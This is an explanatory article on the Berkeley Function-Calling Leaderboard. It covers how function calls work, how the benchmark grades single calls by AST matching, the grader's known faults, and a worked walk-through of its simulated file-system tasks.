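# The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and its file-system tasks as a test of tool use

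## What is function calling, and why was a leaderboard built for it?

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, that tests whether large language models call software functions correctly. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in February 2024 and have enlarged it three times since. A function call (or tool call) is a structured request by a model to run a named function with given arguments. "Tool" and "function" mean the same thing in this literature. A language model alone only produces text, and its knowledge stops at the end of its training. With function calls, it can look up today's weather, query a company's database, move a file or issue a refund. Mistakes then do more harm than a wrong sentence would. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues,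 2026) gives the examples of transferring money and deleting data, where the effects of a wrong call can be irreversible.

### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, explains the procedure with a question about the weather. Suppose a developer has a program that looks up current conditions and wants a chatbot to be able to use it. The developer first writes a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the function: its name, its purpose, its parameters, their types, and which of them are required. Real schemas are in JSON, a text format for nested names and values. Without the punctuation, the one for the weather function amounts to this:

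```
name:         get_weather
purpose:      current weather for a place
parameters:   location   text                         required
              units      "celsius" or "fahrenheit"    required
```

The developer's program sends this schema to the model together with the user's message, a question about the weather in Paris. The model can respond in ordinary prose or with a call. Here a call is the right response:

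```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

The function has not run yet, because the call is only text in an agreed form and the model cannot run it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model outputs requests, and the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers) carries them out. In the example, the developer's program reads the call, runs the weather function with those two values, and gets back a small record with a temperature of 25 and the unit C. It then sends the model a second request containing the schema, question, call and result. This time the model outputs a sentence telling the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris today.

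A model can get a function call wrong by picking the wrong function, omitting a required parameter, supplying a value of the wrong type, or making a call when none of the available functions fits the request. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) says BFCL measures how well a model selects the tool, formats the call, fills in the arguments, and abstains when no tool is appropriate.

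The simplest BFCL tasks therefore end when the model writes a function call, and the model passes or fails on that call alone. In one task, which appears in full in audEERING's *berkeley-function-calling-leaderboard*, a repackaged copy of the task data, the model is given a single function that calculates a person's nutritional needs from six required parameters. The user describes a female client aged 80, 170 cm tall and weighing 59 kg, with an activity level of 4, who wants to reduce her weight. Four of the six values are numbers that the model can copy straight from the message. The model has to infer the last value, the goal, because the parameter's description allows only "lose", "gain" or "maintain", and the user wrote none of those words. The reference solution, the answer recorded as correct, has "lose". The record contains no nutritional figures and no reply to the user.

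### Turns, steps and agents

Many requests need more than one call. If the user wants the weather in both Paris and Bogotá, the two calls are independent and the model can output them together. Other calls form a chain, in which the result of one supplies an argument for the next. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that with ordinary JSON calls, each step in the chain requires another model output, because the model has to receive one result before it can write the next call.

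A *turn* is one user message and everything the model does before the next user message. A *step* is one model output within a turn, usually one or more calls followed by their results. For example, if a user asks to see a report in a folder, the model might call a function that lists the files, read the list, call a second function that opens the right file, and then reply. That is one turn with two rounds of calls. If the user then asks to rename the file, a second turn begins. *LEAP* (2026), which uses BFCL's conversations to train and test agents, also describes each user turn as one or more groups of calls followed by a reply in natural language. Other sources use the terms more loosely. Patel and colleagues, for example, refer to two "model turns" where the vocabulary used for BFCL would count two steps of a single turn.

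In this setting, an agent is a model run in a loop. A program runs each call the model makes and returns the result, until the model replies without making another call. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to ReAct, a prompting method in which the model repeatedly wrote out its reasoning, took an action, and observed the result.

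A model's accuracy on single function calls doesn't reliably predict its success on jobs that take many calls, partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, it will get all ten calls in a job right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Real agents may do better than this, because an error message can prompt a correction, or worse, because an early mistake can cause errors in every later call.

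### Native mode and prompt mode

Developers can connect a model to functions in two ways, and BFCL tests both. In native mode, the developer passes the schemas through a dedicated part of the model provider's interface and receives calls as structured data. In prompt mode, the developer writes the schemas into the prompt, adds instructions on how to write a call, and extracts the call from the model's text.

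OpenAI added native mode to its interface on June 13, 2023. The company's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that it had fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to detect when a function was needed and to respond with JSON that fits the function's signature. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* explains that developers using the early format for Claude models defined functions in the prompt itself. Anthropic urges them to move to the newer structure, which it considered more reliable, especially for complex tasks. According to Ye and colleagues, most open and proprietary models now offer function calling in much the same form.

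In both modes, the model reads function descriptions and writes text. OpenAI tells developers that its native interface inserts the descriptions into the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, using a syntax the model was trained on. Native mode differs in that the model has been trained on the format and the provider, rather than the developer, turns the output into a structured call.

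The software package for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* marks native mode by adding "-FC" to a model's name, so one model can have an entry in each mode. For prompt mode, the package needs code to build the prompt and code to parse the answer. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact text formats for agents, changed exactly those two pieces to present schemas and read calls in other notations. Some developers now have the model write a short program that calls the functions. Patel and colleagues tested this approach but still treat separate JSON calls as the standard pattern in deployed systems.

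### The Gorilla project and the two obstacles

The leaderboard grew out of Gorilla, a Berkeley project that began with a model. In *Gorilla* (May 2023), Patil, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, to write API calls. An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. To train and test the model, they assembled APIBench, a collection of 1,645 calls from three public hubs of machine-learning models, and had GPT-4 write matching user requests.

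In their tests, such calls were often wrong. Working from the request alone, without documentation, GPT-4 gave a correct call for 38.7% of the Torch Hub requests. For another 36.6% it invented a function, meaning that its call matched nothing in the database. On TensorFlow Hub it invented functions for 78.7% of requests. Gorilla did so for 7.0% and 5.4% respectively, but its lead is not very surprising because it had trained on calls from these same hubs. GPT-4's rates are more informative because they show how often a strong general model made up a function when it had to recall one from memory. Function calling now removes part of that difficulty by supplying the list of available functions with the request.

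The group then built OpenFunctions, an open model for function calling, and released its second version on February 25, 2024. The leaderboard went live the next day, so the group was ranking its own model alongside everyone else's. In March, Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the group's model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. However, the group publishes the tasks and the grading code, and outsiders have been able to rerun both.

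The fullest statement of the purpose came later, in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard benchmark for function calling had existed, and they name two obstacles: it is hard to determine when a function call is valid, and hard to acquire varied real-world functions. There were earlier benchmarks, though by their account none was standard. Hu and colleagues list one of them, API-Bank, which covered planning, calling and the final response.

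It is hard to check whether a function call is valid because one request can have many right answers. Patil, Zhang and colleagues had already met this problem in 2023. A user who wanted to classify an image could properly use any of more than 40 models in their collection, and one family, DenseNet, came in four configurations. No simple test of the output shows whether the language model's choice was as good as the recorded one. Two calls may also differ only in spacing or in the order of their arguments and still mean the same thing. The BFCL team wrote 100 tasks on SQL, the standard language for database queries, but left the whole category out of the leaderboard's calculations. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (2024), the card that accompanies the dataset, explains that too many different calls achieve the same result.

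Running every call and checking the result would avoid some of this, but it requires a working copy of every function. For most single calls, the team instead compared the structure of the call with a list of accepted answers, a method known as AST matching. Patil, Mao and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary that the advantage of this method is scale, since a benchmark that does not have to run its functions can include thousands of them.

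The group's own APIBench was a convenient collection, but it lacked variety. All of its functions loaded machine-learning models, and GPT-4 wrote all of its requests by imitating a handful of human examples. For BFCL, the team combined functions and prompts curated by experts with others contributed by users. Most of the functions are in Python, with smaller sets in Java and JavaScript.

### Versions and headline result

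Each version added tasks to those already there. The version dates below come from the release notes of the Gorilla project.

| Release | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | February 26, 2024 | Single-turn calls, from an expert-curated set |
| V2 | August 20, 2024 | Functions and requests that companies and users contributed |
| V3 | September 21, 2024 | Multi-turn conversations in simulated environments, including a file system |
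| V4 | July 17, 2025 | Web search, memory, and sensitivity to format |
| ICML paper | July 17, 2025 (presented) | The peer-reviewed account of the benchmark |

Because the old tasks stay in, "BFCL scores" from different papers can come from different tests. Patel and colleagues report results "on BFCL v4", but their 309 tasks come from eight single-turn categories, which leave out conversations, web search and memory. *Notation Matters* also cites version 4, but covers both the curated single-turn tasks and the multi-turn ones. *LEAP* reports on 60 multi-turn tasks.

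The ICML paper's main conclusion is that the best models excel at single-turn calls, while memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remain open challenges. The researchers' plain-language summary describes a "split personality" in leading models, which do very well on one-shot questions but stumble when they have to keep track of context, manage a long conversation or decide not to act. Models have improved a great deal since those tested in mid-2025, but the split is still a reason to use the benchmark. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a study of training agents to reflect on their actions, includes BFCL because a model can be close to the ceiling on the curated single-turn tasks while failing the multi-turn categories.

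Patil, Mao and colleagues also call BFCL the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. They are judging their own work, but research from 2026 supports the claim fairly well, since papers on uncertainty estimates, text formats, agent training and new open models all use BFCL tasks. Developers and buyers are therefore likely to see a BFCL score when they choose a model. They usually want to know whether an agent built on the model will handle their own files, customers and payments, rather than whether it can fill in six parameters about a client's diet. How much can they infer from a high score about how an agent will perform at work?

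On Patel and colleagues' 309 tasks, with ordinary JSON calls and their own scoring program, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 81.9% right, while GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest models in the study, got 72.2%. The margins of error, about 4 and 5 points, are too small to explain the gap. But GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.8% on the same tasks when it wrote its calls as a Python script, so it would be odd to conclude from the JSON scores that the older model is the better agent.

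## How does BFCL grade a single function call?

Patel and colleagues graded those calls with their own scoring program, and another program might have accepted different calls. BFCL's official grader applies fixed rules to single-turn tasks, in which the user sends one message and the model responds once. It parses the model's call and compares it with the reference solution, which for these tasks lists one or more accepted values for each parameter.

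### The single-turn categories

The categories differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it has to make. In a *simple* task, the model has one function and must call it once. In a *multiple* task, it has several functions and must pick the right one. A *parallel* task needs several calls to the one available function, and a *parallel multiple* task needs several calls, with several functions to choose from. *Granite Code Models* (2024) sorts the four in the same way. "Multiple" refers to the number of available functions, but the name sometimes causes confusion. For example, NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* describes the category as several calls in sequence.

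*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a parallel task in which the user asks for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The available function takes one amount, one city and one state, so the model has to call it three times.

| Category | Curated tasks | Live tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 Python, 100 Java, 50 JavaScript | 258 | Call the only function once |
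| Multiple | 200 | 1,053 | Choose one function and call it |
| Parallel | 200 | 16 | Call one function several times |
| Parallel multiple | 200 | 24 | Choose among functions and make several calls |
| Irrelevance | 240 | about 880 | Make no call |
| Relevance | none | under 20 | Make some call |

The Java and JavaScript tasks require values written in those languages' notation. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) raises the concern that these tasks test knowledge of syntax, such as how to create an object in Java, as well as the ability to call functions.

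"Live" refers to where the tasks came from. Each live task is a fixed record of a user's request and function definitions, and BFCL grades it by the same rules as a curated task, though *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, calls the live tasks dynamic and interactive. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as diverse and noisy, with ambiguous requests and nested parameters. They are also harder than the curated tasks. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models, most of them from 2026, with a more lenient grader than BFCL's own, and the models scored 86% to 96% on a sample of 100 curated tasks and 63% to 79% on 139 live ones.

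The curated tasks may be easier partly because they resemble each other. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) compared the requests in the 1,240 curated Python tasks with an equal number generated by the researchers' own method. The BFCL requests were less varied on eleven of twelve measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. The researchers had tuned their method to do well on eight of those measures, but the BFCL requests were also less varied on all four of the others.

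Two of the live categories have too few tasks to show which model is better. Yuan and colleagues merged several specialised models into one, and write that it "significantly outperforms" the tool-use specialist on live parallel multiple tasks, by 70.83% to 58.33%. The category has only 24 tasks, so the merged model got 17 right and the specialist got 14.

### Matching a call step by step

Suppose that a model can use a function for booking rooms. It has three required parameters (location, date and number of people) and one optional parameter, the length of the booking in minutes, which defaults to 60. The user writes: "Book the office conference room for eight people on the 15th of June." The reference solution might be:

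```
function:   book_room
location:   "office conference room" or "conference room"
date:       "15th June" or "June 15th"
people:     8
minutes:    60, or left out
```

Here are three possible outputs:

```
A   book_room(location="Office conference room", date="15th June", people=8)
B   book_room(location="Office conference room", date="16th June", people=8)
C   book_room(location="Office conference room", date="15 June", people=8)
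```

The grader first parses the output into an abstract syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. Parsing discards spacing and argument order, so neither affects the grade. In native mode, the call arrives as structured data, which the harness converts into the same form. If the output does not parse as a call, the model fails the task.

BFCL next checks the function's name, which must match exactly except for dots. Some models' interfaces do not accept dots in function names, and EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the benchmark in another evaluation tool, describes a setting that converts them to underscores.

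The grader then checks the parameters. The call must include every required parameter, and it fails if it includes any parameter that appears in neither the schema nor the reference solution. All three outputs omit the length of the booking, which is allowed because the reference solution marks it as optional. If a model does supply an optional parameter, its value must be one of the accepted ones, so a booking of 90 minutes would fail.

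The grader then checks types. The number of people must be an integer, so "8" in quotation marks, which is text, would fail. Faulty serving software can introduce this error even when the model did not make it. The grader accepts a whole number where the schema asks for a decimal. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), true-or-false values must match directly and lists must match in order.

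Finally, the grader checks whether each value is among the accepted ones. For text, it first converts capitals to lower case and removes spaces and several punctuation marks, so that "April 1, 2024" and "april 1 2024" count as the same date. Output A passes despite its capital "O". Output B fails, as it should, because it books the wrong day. Output C also fails, but only because the list of accepted values omits "15 June", which any person would read as the day the user asked for. The grader reduces it to "15june", which matches neither "15thjune" nor "june15th", the reduced forms of the accepted values.

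The room-booking task is an invented example, but Agarwal and colleagues found a real case in which a model's "15 June" was marked wrong because the recorded answer was "15th June".

For parallel tasks, the grader takes each recorded call in turn and looks for a call from the model that satisfies it and hasn't already been matched. The model can make the calls in any order, but it must make the same number as recorded, and one wrong call fails the whole task. In the sales-tax example, two correct calls and a third with a mistyped amount would score zero.

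The all-or-nothing rule makes it useful to know how a model fails. Greenstein and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each on a different synthetic dataset: their own, ToolAce and APIGen. They then sorted the errors on the 200 curated parallel multiple tasks:

| Training data | Output did not parse | Wrong number of calls | Right number, but a call did not match | Score |
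|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstein and colleagues' own | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| ToolAce | 2% | 36% | 7% | 55% |
| APIGen | 1% | 5.5% | 10% | 83.5% |

The model trained on ToolAce got the contents of its calls wrong no more often than the other models. Its low score comes almost entirely from making the wrong number of calls, usually too few. A developer could perhaps work around that by letting the model continue after its first output, which these tasks don't allow.

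Other graders that follow "BFCL rules" may not apply all of them. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has a language model judge the calls using a written version of the rules. Its instructions still require an exact number of calls, but they allow some conversion between text and integers, which BFCL's own grader does not.

### Why BFCL matches calls instead of running them

Running a call would settle some of these cases. If the booking program accepts "15 June" and books the room, the model was right. But this would require a working copy of every function, so Patil and colleagues chose matching. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that running the calls was infeasible for their collection of more than 150,000 requests, since many of the functions belong to private services run by other companies.

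BFCL did run some calls in its early versions. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, describes a benchmark of about 2,000 tasks with three kinds of grading: AST matching, execution and relevance detection. In one of the executable tasks, which Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces, the user asks about a game and the model has to call a function that calculates a binomial probability. The grader ran the model's call and the recorded call and compared the outputs. For calls to web services, according to *Reasoning through Exploration*, it checked only whether the call worked and whether the response had the right structure. An exact comparison would be little use for a value like an exchange rate, which may have changed since the task was written.

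These categories were hard to maintain. According to NVIDIA's guide, users need at least four access keys for outside services, including one for exchange rates and one for geographic look-ups. If one of those services changes or shuts down, a correct call fails. The categories have since been dropped from the standard set. EvalScope, which uses the October 2025 release of the BFCL package, lists 17 categories for version 3, none of them executable, although its description of the grading still mentions execution. BFCL still runs calls in other parts of the benchmark, such as the multi-turn tasks, where it simulates the whole environment and compares the resulting state and the returned results with those of the reference solution.

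Grading calls by executing them would also have been imperfect. It would allow "15 June" if the program accepts it, but it could also pass a wrong call that happens to produce the right output, such as a search with the wrong filter that still returns the one matching record.

A language model could also do the grading, as in *UniACE*. Agarwal and colleagues tried this and rejected it for their main labels because the judge was expensive and inconsistent, and often accepted calls in which a value was subtly wrong. That is a serious weakness when one extra digit can turn an order for 150 shares into one for 1,500. AST matching instead rejects some correct calls, but it does so consistently, and anyone can look up the reason.

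### When the right response is no call

In an irrelevance task, none of the available functions suits the request, so the model should not call any. The grader only checks whether the output contains a function call, and the model passes if it doesn't.

A model that outputs nothing would therefore score 100% on irrelevance, as would one that replied to every request with an apology, an invented fact or a call too garbled to parse. If every task counted equally, either model would score about 19% on the curated Python set (240 of 1,240) without making a usable call. Both would score zero on the simple, multiple and parallel tasks, so readers can spot the problem by comparing the irrelevance score with the others.

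Models can also fail in the opposite way, by calling a function when none is relevant. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model that Greenstein and colleagues used scored 1.3% on irrelevance, correctly making no call on 3 of the 240 tasks. It got half of the simple tasks right. It seems to have called functions just because they were available.

Fine-tuning eliminated most of these wrongful calls. In the 240 tasks, the model trained on the researchers' own data made 17, the one trained on ToolAce made 11, and the one trained on APIGen made 6. In every case, the available function resembled the request in its name or its parameters. For example, when the user wrote "Find out about traffic laws in Texas", the first model called `lawsuit_search`, which, judging by its name, finds court cases rather than traffic rules.

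A model's rank on irrelevance, where it should not call any function, is a poor guide to its rank on other tasks. The model trained on APIGen scored highest of the three on irrelevance (97.5%) but lowest on simple Python tasks (61.5%). The model trained on the researchers' own data scored lowest on irrelevance (92.9%) but had the highest average over all the curated Python tasks (85.2%). A developer whose functions can delete files or move money might reasonably prefer the more cautious model, but could not identify it from the average score.

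Relevance tasks are meant to catch a model that too often fails to call a function. At least one function suits the request, and the model passes if it makes a call. The *Bielik* report notes that this check does not necessarily cover the parameters, so a call with the wrong values can pass. There are fewer than 20 of these tasks, so each one is worth more than five percentage points of the category's score. The simple and multiple tasks are a much better test of whether a model calls functions when it should.

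### Sensible calls that the grader rejects

Agarwal and colleagues needed a dependable grader to train a router, a small model that sends each request to the cheapest large model likely to get the call right. They ran BFCL's grader on five datasets, studied the calls it rejected, and identified five recurring faults. All their examples come from the outputs of one model, GPT-5.3-chat.

| Fault | The model's call | Reference solution | Fix in *Switchcraft* |
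|---|---|---|---|
| Order of lists | Book search with the keywords "haunted house", "mystery" | The same keywords in reverse order | Ignore the order |
| Omitted defaults | Left out the page number, which the schema says is 0 by default | Page number 0 | Read the default from the schema |
| Wording of text | "1990-05-15T00:00:00"; "15 June" | The same time with a final "Z"; "15th June" | Put text into a standard form, then accept close paraphrases |
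| Nested objects | Login details for two services, grouped in one object | Identical | Add the missing types and compare level by level |
| Lists of lists | Three lists of numbers, to find what they have in common | Identical | Use the schema to decide what the inner lists mean |

In the last two rows, the model gave exactly the recorded answer and still failed. For nested objects, this happens because BFCL's grader looks up each type name in a table that has no entry for "object", the standard JSON name for a group of named values. The program stops with an error, and the task counts as wrong. BFCL's own schemas call this type "dict", so the problem mainly affects people who use the grader on other data.

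The lists of lists fail because BFCL's reference solutions put every accepted value inside a list of alternatives. When that list contains three lists of numbers, the grader treats them as three alternative answers and accepts only one of them, not all three together. Whoever prepares the data can prevent this by adding another pair of brackets, which makes the three lists a single answer.

The problem with omitted defaults also lies mostly in the test data. BFCL's format lets a test's author mark a parameter that the model may leave out, as in the room-booking example, but the recorded page number evidently had no such mark. Agarwal and colleagues' fix is still useful because it works even when the test's author forgets to add the mark.

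Rejecting a list because of its order, by contrast, is a fault in the matching rule. An author could list every acceptable order, but five keywords can be arranged in 120 ways. Some wording mismatches, such as "15 June", come from a missing alternative that an author could have added, but a general rule would handle equivalent timestamps better. (Agarwal and colleagues also blame capital letters and spaces for some mismatches, but according to their own table the comparison ignores case, and BFCL's code removes spaces before it compares text.) Users' phrasing adds to the difficulty, since a model often copies its values from the request. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025) reworded requests from a BFCL single-turn set without changing their meaning, and its analysis of the failures points to weaknesses in the benchmarks' evaluation as well as in the models.

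These fixes can make a grader accept wrong calls. If it ignores order in every simple list, it will accept a pair of coordinates with latitude and longitude swapped. For paraphrases, *Switchcraft* compares numerical representations of the two texts and accepts them if their similarity is above 0.85, but two sentences that differ only in the word "not" can be very similar by this measure. Agarwal and colleagues checked their grader with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a language-model judge, but they do not report how often it accepts a wrong call.

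The choice of grader greatly affects scores on datasets other than BFCL's own. With a different grader, accuracy for the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs rose from 17% to 82% on xLAM-60K, a large synthetic set, and from 0% to 53% on ConFETTI, a set of conversations written by human annotators. Anyone who applies BFCL's grader to their own functions should check a sample of the rejected calls before trusting the score.

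On BFCL's own data the difference is much smaller. Across 2,351 single-turn tasks, Agarwal and colleagues' grader accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's accepted, which raised GPT-5.3-chat's accuracy from 84.1% to 86.7%. BFCL's grader had failed the model on only about 373 tasks, so if all of those 67 calls were correct, almost one in five of the recorded failures was a grading error.

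## What does a model have to do in the file-system tasks?

In the file-system tasks, a user asks the model to move, search, sort or compare files over several turns. The model does this by calling functions named after Unix commands, the short commands that people type to operate Linux and Mac computers. As in BFCL's other multi-turn tasks, the harness (the software that prompts the model and records its score) runs each call in a simulated service and returns the result to the model, instead of matching the call against an expected one.

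### The simulated services

Each service is a Python class, which combines data with the functions that read or change it. At the start of a task, the harness makes a fresh copy of the class and loads the task's starting data. The copy lasts for the whole conversation, so a folder that the model creates in the first turn still exists in the fourth. Everything runs inside the BFCL package, so a correct call can't fail because an outside company has changed its service, as could happen in the old executable tasks.

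*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) counts eight services with a total of 128 functions in the March 2026 release. Besides the file system, these include simulations of a car's controls, a stock-trading account, a travel-booking service, a messaging service, Twitter and a support-ticket system, along with a set of maths functions that change no data. The reference solutions use only 81 of the 128 functions. The file system appears in 50 of the benchmark's 200 basic conversations, sometimes together with another service.

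### GorillaFileSystem

The file-system class, `GorillaFileSystem`, keeps its files in memory and never touches the computer's disk. Each task supplies the starting files as a nested record of directories and their contents, including the text of each file. In `multi_turn_base_0`, for example, the `workspace` directory contains the `document` directory, which contains `final_report.pdf`, a file with one line of text.

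When the class loads this record, the outermost directory, `workspace`, becomes the root of the file system and the model's starting point. The model does not see the record. It has to learn which files exist from the user's messages or by calling functions. It has 18 functions for working with files:

| Function | What it does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `pwd` | Shows where the model is | The path of the current directory |
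| `ls` | Lists the current directory, including hidden files on request | A list of names |
| `cd` | Enters a folder in the current directory, or goes up one level with ".." | The new directory, or an empty result after ".." |
| `find` | Looks through a directory and everything below it for a name | A list of paths |
| `cat` | Reads a file | The whole text |
| `tail` | Reads the end of a file | The last 10 lines, or another number |
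| `grep` | Searches one file for some text | The matching lines |
| `sort` | Sorts the lines of a file | The sorted text |
| `wc` | Counts lines, words or characters | The count |
| `diff` | Compares two files | The lines that differ |
| `du` | Measures disk use | The size |
| `mkdir`, `touch` | Create a directory or an empty file | Nothing |
| `echo` | Displays text, or writes it to a file | The text, or nothing if it wrote to a file |
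| `cp`, `mv` | Copy an item; move or rename it | A message |
| `rm`, `rmdir` | Delete an item; delete a directory | A message |

Kovalenko and Redchych ran every function from a range of starting states and compared the data before and after. Ten of the 18 functions only read, seven can change the files, and `cd` changes only the current directory. They class four of the seven as destructive, namely `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv` and `echo`. `echo` replaces whatever the file contained, so a model that uses it to add a line to someone's notes will erase the rest of them. Its description mentions writing to a file but not overwriting it. To add a line safely, the model has to read the old text with `cat` and write the old and new text together.

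When a call fails, the function returns a record with an `error` field, worded like a real Unix error message. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), a study of how richer feedback helps agents learn, gives the example "tail: config.py: No such file or directory". A successful call can be less informative. `mkdir` returns nothing when it works, so in another example from the study, the model has to infer from an empty result that it has created the directory.

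A failed call doesn't fail the task, because the model can read the error and try again in the same turn. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 71.5% of the 200 basic conversations despite making 86 failed calls across all the services.

Paths are an obvious source of errors. Most of the functions accept only the name of something in the current directory, not a path such as `document/temp`. `find` accepts a path and returns paths, but the model can't pass those paths to the functions that take only names. In the task `multi_turn_base_3`, the user wants to find all files with "test" in their names and copy them to a backup folder. `find` locates two such files in `projects/photography`. The reference solution then enters the two directories in turn and copies the files by name, one at a time.

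The same restriction applies to the destination of a move. According to its description, `mv` can move a file into a folder in the current directory or rename it, but the destination can't be a path. To move a file up a level, the model would apparently have to read the file, go up, write a new copy, go back down and delete the original.

### A task from start to finish

The user in `multi_turn_base_0` makes four requests, one per turn. At the start, the files look like this:

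```
workspace/                     (the model starts here)
├── document/
│   ├── final_report.pdf
│   └── previous_report.pdf
└── archive/
```

*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a study of training agents for long tasks, ran the reference solution for this conversation and recorded what each call returned.

**Turn 1.** The user wants `final_report.pdf` in a directory called `temp` inside `document`, and the model has to create that directory.

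```
cd(folder="document")                               returns: document
mkdir(dir_name="temp")                              returns: nothing
mv(source="final_report.pdf", destination="temp")   returns: a message that

the file has moved
```

The model can output the three calls together or one at a time. Outputting them one at a time takes more steps, but the model gets each result before it makes the next call.

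A model that skips the first call is still in `workspace`, so `mkdir` creates `temp` in the wrong place and reports no error. `mv` then fails because there is no `final_report.pdf` in `workspace`. Changing the source to `document/final_report.pdf` doesn't help, since `mv` accepts only names, not paths. The model can still correct the mistake and finish the task, but it should also delete the misplaced `temp`, because BFCL compares the whole directory tree with the one the reference solution produces.

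A missing `mkdir` call is harder to notice. If no directory has the destination's name, `mv` treats the destination as a new file name. The report becomes a file called `temp`, and `mv` returns a message that looks like success.

**Turn 2.** The user asks for the parts of the file about "budget analysis".

```
cd(folder="temp")                                   returns: temp
grep(file_name="final_report.pdf",
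     pattern="budget analysis")                     returns: the one matching line
```

After the first turn, the model is in `document` and the file is in `temp`, so the model has to enter `temp` before it can search the file. Calling `grep` from `document` fails whether the model gives the file's name or its path.

**Turn 3.** The user asks the model to sort the report by line.

```
sort(file_name="final_report.pdf")                  returns: the sorted text
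```

The report has only one line, so sorting it makes no difference. The request is also ambiguous, because someone who asks for a sorted file might well expect the file itself to change. `sort` only returns the sorted text, and the reference solution stops there. A model that then saved the text with `echo` would still pass here. With a longer file, the saved contents would differ from those in the reference solution, and the model could fail even though it had arguably done what the user asked.

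**Turn 4.** The user wants `previous_report.pdf` in `temp` as well, and then a comparison of the two reports.

```
cd(folder="..")                                     returns: an empty result
mv(source="previous_report.pdf",
   destination="temp")                              returns: a message that

the file has moved
cd(folder="temp")                                   returns: temp
diff(file_name1="final_report.pdf",
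     file_name2="previous_report.pdf")              returns: both lines, marked

"-" and "+"
```

The model has been in `temp` since the second turn and has to remember this, because the other report is one level up. Going up returns an empty result that doesn't include the new location, so a careful model might call `pwd` to check. The files finally look like this:

```
workspace/
├── document/
│   └── temp/                  (the model ends here)
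│       ├── final_report.pdf
│       └── previous_report.pdf
└── archive/
```

This example took ten calls, which is more than usual. Kovalenko and Redchych count 734 turns and 1,142 reference calls in the 200 basic conversations, or just under six calls per conversation. A model that can handle the simple single-turn tasks should be able to write any one of the calls in the example. The hard part is choosing the right call, which depends on the current directory and what the model has already moved.

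Looking around the file system before acting helps a model use the right names. In `multi_turn_base_2`, the user tells the model to go into the "document" folder, but the folder is called `documents`. A model that calls `ls` first will see this. Over the 200 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 read-only calls that were not in the reference solutions. BFCL does not penalise such calls.

*SkillBoost* (2026), a study of written instructions ("skills") for models, reproduces an early set for BFCL that nevertheless forbids `ls`, `pwd`, `cd` and `find` unless the user explicitly requests them. A model that followed this rule literally could not complete the first turn of the worked example, which needs `cd`.

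### What a real shell has that the simulation lacks

BFCL's file-system functions are named after commands for a shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. The model fills in a function's named parameters, and Python code imitates a small part of what the real command would do. The model never writes a command line, so the tasks test less shell skill than the function names suggest.

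| Feature of a real shell | In `GorillaFileSystem` |
|---|---|
| Pipes, which feed one command's output into the next | None. The model has to copy text from one result into its next call |
| Redirection, which saves a command's output to a file | Only `echo` can write text to a file, and it overwrites. The model can't append |
| Flags, which change how a command works | A handful, such as hidden files for `ls` and the number of lines for `tail`. `sort` and `grep` have none |
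| Wildcards and variables | None |
| Scripts | None. The model can write text to a file but can't run it, and it has no loops or conditions |
| Permissions | None. Files have no owners or access rights, and there is no administrator account |
| Processes | None. The model can't start a program, leave it running or stop it |
| Exit codes, the numbers by which commands signal success or failure | None. The model has to look for an `error` field |

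A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a model can build a pipeline, debug a script, handle a "permission denied" message or stop a frozen program. It is also no evidence that the model knows the many flags that make the real `grep` and `find` useful.

The simulated file system is much simpler than a real one. In `multi_turn_base_1`, a user called Alex asks whether the current directory is under Alex's name. On Linux, that would be a question about ownership, but the simulation doesn't record owners. The directory happens to be called `alex`, and the reference solution lists its contents.

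The files are equally simple. `final_report.pdf` is one line of plain text, so `grep` can search it. A real PDF usually compresses its text, so the same search would probably find nothing and the model would need another program to extract the text. The photographs in `multi_turn_base_3` are also short text.

In other ways, the simulation is more awkward than a shell. Someone at a real command line could do the first turn of the worked example without changing directory:

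```
mkdir document/temp && mv document/final_report.pdf document/temp/
```

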